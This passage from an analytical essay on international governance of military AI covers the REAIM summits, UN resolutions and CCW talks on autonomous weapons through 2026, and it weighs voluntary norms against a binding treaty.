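The process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. By mid-2026 the United States had suspended its work on the Declaration despite considerable support for it among like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits the technology's use to "any lawful use". Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits could take over some of the Declaration's work of helping other countries build expertise.

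## Voluntary norms or binding law

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons thought the Call to Action asked too little of governments and feared it would help them delay binding rules. Its supporters thought a stricter text would have attracted fewer governments. The two sides also disagreed about scope. The campaigners mainly wanted to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, while the summit covered every military use of AI.

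### The case for a modest text

The supporters' best evidence is that the United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. Years of talks in the CCW expert group, where both take part, had produced only 11 non-binding principles. At least one of the two would probably not have endorsed a text with deadlines or a ban.

Supporters also point out that military AI includes more than autonomous weapons. If software picks a target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not autonomous, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply. Such cases are already common. Klare reported that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026.

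The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, says that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" and do the opposite in the wrong ones. On this view, officers, engineers and lawyers should first work out what counts as good use, and any new law can wait until they have. The Dutch representative told the committee that the sponsors of the talks "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

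HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, adds that different forums can handle different tasks, from technical standards to political negotiation, and can strengthen one another if governments coordinate them. If that is right, a summit need not weaken treaty talks.

Leaving the outcome of the talks open makes it easy for a wary government to join, because it can take part without committing to a particular result. But the talks may then never produce a result, which is what the campaigners fear.

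### The case for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped found it, and Amnesty International is a member. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws instead of guidelines. It pointed out that neither of the first two summits had produced or even recommended new binding rules. Its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said the use of AI in Gaza and Ukraine already showed the danger.

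The campaigners' worry about delay is plausible. A foreign minister who has endorsed a declaration can tell parliament that the country is acting on military AI, which eases the pressure for a treaty. Governments that want no treaty can cite the declaration as proof that none is needed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) describes how a handful of military powers repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. In November 2023, nine months after the summit in The Hague, the CCW states agreed only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

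Stop Killer Robots wants the military AI discussed at the summits to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, and it rejects any tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing". This position could cover targeting software even when an officer approves each strike. A rule that broad would be much harder to negotiate, because armies already rely on such software.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the summit's approach will prevent the uses of military AI it condemns. He has warned for years that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch thousands of them. The Call to Action offers little protection against this, since an army could test such a swarm, train its operators and name a responsible officer, and still comply with the text.

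A treaty has weaknesses too, since it binds only the states that join, and they can leave. When the General Assembly voted in December 2025 to support the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, several of the treaty's members reportedly intended to withdraw, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the armies most likely to build them. But it would give courts and parliaments in the member states rules to enforce, and might make such weapons harder for outsiders to sell or justify.

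### A critic who wanted better summits

Wichuta Teeratanabodee, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, took a position between the two camps a month after the summit. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023), Teeratanabodee called the forum essential but found three faults in its text.

The Call to Action had no concrete plans that anyone could track. She suggested that each state involved draw up a roadmap for itself or its region, and that progress be checked at the Seoul summit. This would have shown which governments were serious.

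She also objected that the text treated very different uses alike. Software that schedules lorries and a weapon that picks its own targets need different rules, because the likely harm to civilians is so different. This criticism is persuasive. The hosts valued the text's breadth, but wording that applies to both the software and the weapon can't set strict requirements for either.

Finally, although the text praises cooperation with companies and civil society, states drafted it alone. Outsiders had some influence through the Dutch consultations beforehand, but Teeratanabodee thought that developers could have said which commitments were feasible and that campaign groups could have raised human rights concerns that diplomats missed.

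### Did firmer commitments follow?

The Seoul summit of September 2024, held 19 months after the one in The Hague, supports the hosts' strategy of starting modestly. Sixty-one states, including the United States but not China, endorsed its *Blueprint for Action*, four more than had endorsed the Call to Action. The Blueprint is also firmer and more detailed, and it calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a subject missing from the earlier text.

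The outcome of the third summit, in A Coruña, is harder to interpret. Eighty-five delegations attended, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsers of the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. Neither the United States nor China is among them. The list shows endorsements "as of today", so more states may join.

The totals of 57, 61 and 45 count support for three different texts, so the drop to 45 does not by itself mean that support for responsible military AI has fallen. A government can accept a general statement about responsibility and refuse a more practical one, and a demanding text backed by 45 states could be worth more than a vague one backed by 57.

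Some countries have also joined since 2023, and others have dropped out. Ukraine, which did not attend in 2023, is on the Spanish list, as are Ghana, Kenya and Senegal. The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, compared with 27 of 30 in The Hague. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing, and Poland also abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025. Countries that fear a Russian attack may be reluctant to limit a technology that could help them resist one, although Finland, which has a long border with Russia, and Ukraine, which is at war with it, both endorsed the text.

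The absence of the United States probably has more to do with the change of government in Washington than with the wording, since the new administration had also stopped work on the US Political Declaration. China's reasons are less clear. It voted for the UN resolution on military AI in 2025, so it does not object to discussing the subject. Its representative had already said in The Hague that states should work through the UN.

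Whatever the reasons, these absences badly weaken the supporters' argument. Supporters had defended a vague text as necessary to include both powers, but by 2026 neither was on the list.

The Global Commission, which the Dutch had announced in The Hague, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. The report argues that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the beginning, when changes are still easy to make. The report gave the summits more substance, but it is expert advice that no government has to follow.

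A General Assembly vote that December was a better test of what governments would accept. By 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, the United Nations reported. Only 15 months earlier, in Seoul, the United States had endorsed the Blueprint's call for human control over nuclear weapons. The resolution covers whole systems, however, and a state might have objected to other parts of it. Like the Blueprint, it is not binding.

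### Did the summits draw work away from the UN?

The summits fed into UN work on military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly weeks after the Seoul summit. Their first resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (79/239, 2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. The United Nations reported that 165 states supported it in the disarmament committee and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The UN secretary-general then collected governments' views and published a report in mid-2025.

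The United States supported the first resolution but opposed the second, 80/58, which set up the Geneva talks. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". That fear was out of proportion to a three-day meeting that could not decide anything. The second resolution and the third, in October 2026, still each won about three times as many votes as the Call to Action had endorsers.

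The June 2026 meeting was the UN's first on the subject, according to Klare. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, making escalation and civilian deaths more likely.

Just Security reported that most states there wanted a permanent UN process and that many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. In October they instead got the "structured dialogue" in the third resolution. It sounds more modest than a working group but goes a step beyond informal exchanges.

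At the Geneva meeting, Russia called the REAIM summit process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. The complaint has some basis, because the hosts had not invited Russia and Western states had dominated the programme in The Hague. But exclusion from a summit doesn't explain why Russia voted against resolutions in the General Assembly, where it has a seat. Russia proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides by consensus. American objections had already prevented the commission from meeting formally that year, so the proposal was unlikely to produce results soon.

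Some states will discuss military AI at the UN as long as the talks don't produce rules. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported on a new centre at the UN's disarmament research institute with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for companies.

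The summits will also continue. Kenya used the Geneva meetings to announce that it would host the fourth one in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security considers the Nairobi summit useful because the summits bring in companies, and meeting there could give poorer countries better access to the people who develop the technology. It also warns that too many processes overlap. Smaller foreign ministries already struggle to follow UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. This is the more believable version of the campaigners' worry about delay, because a ministry with two disarmament experts can't send them to every meeting.

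### The treaty talks in 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are the hardest test of voluntary norms, because campaigners thought voluntary texts would damage them. Support for a treaty did not fade after 2023. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution that created an additional UN forum on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A year later, 164 voted for the next resolution, which called on the CCW states to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained, although it says it favours a binding instrument.

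In early September 2026, the CCW expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed by consensus on a text that could lead to rules. The Netherlands called it a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Three weeks later, in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had reworked the text in the last 15 hours and removed a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way.

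If the account is accurate, it weakens the idea that voluntary norms prepare the way for law. The US Political Declaration had called for much the same thing in more detail, yet by 2026 American diplomats would not accept it in a text that might become law.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. By the middle of the week they had wide support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama had also endorsed the voluntary A Coruña text, so these four at least did not see a voluntary text as a substitute for a treaty.

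In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how diplomats weakened the proposal. They first replaced the proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, which were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with the work due to finish by 2028.

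Løvold's account is partisan, but the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Newsday, 2026) agrees on the main points. The conference did not commit to the binding rules that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more negative view of it.

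Both readings are defensible. In 2023 the same states agreed only to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have agreed to produce the instrument itself. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described the task as drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the mandate advanced only one step in three years, and any state can still block the next one.

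There is little evidence that the summits caused this delay. Russia, which objected most strongly, had never taken part in them. The United States had, but by 2026 it was resisting both voluntary and binding rules. The consensus rule let these two governments hold back a majority, and it could have done so even if the summits had never taken place.

The campaigners' better argument is Løvold's conclusion that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. The obvious alternative is the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though the main military powers might not join a treaty negotiated there. Austria, which sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, had been waiting for the conference's result before deciding whether to propose a new process in the Assembly, according to Just Security.
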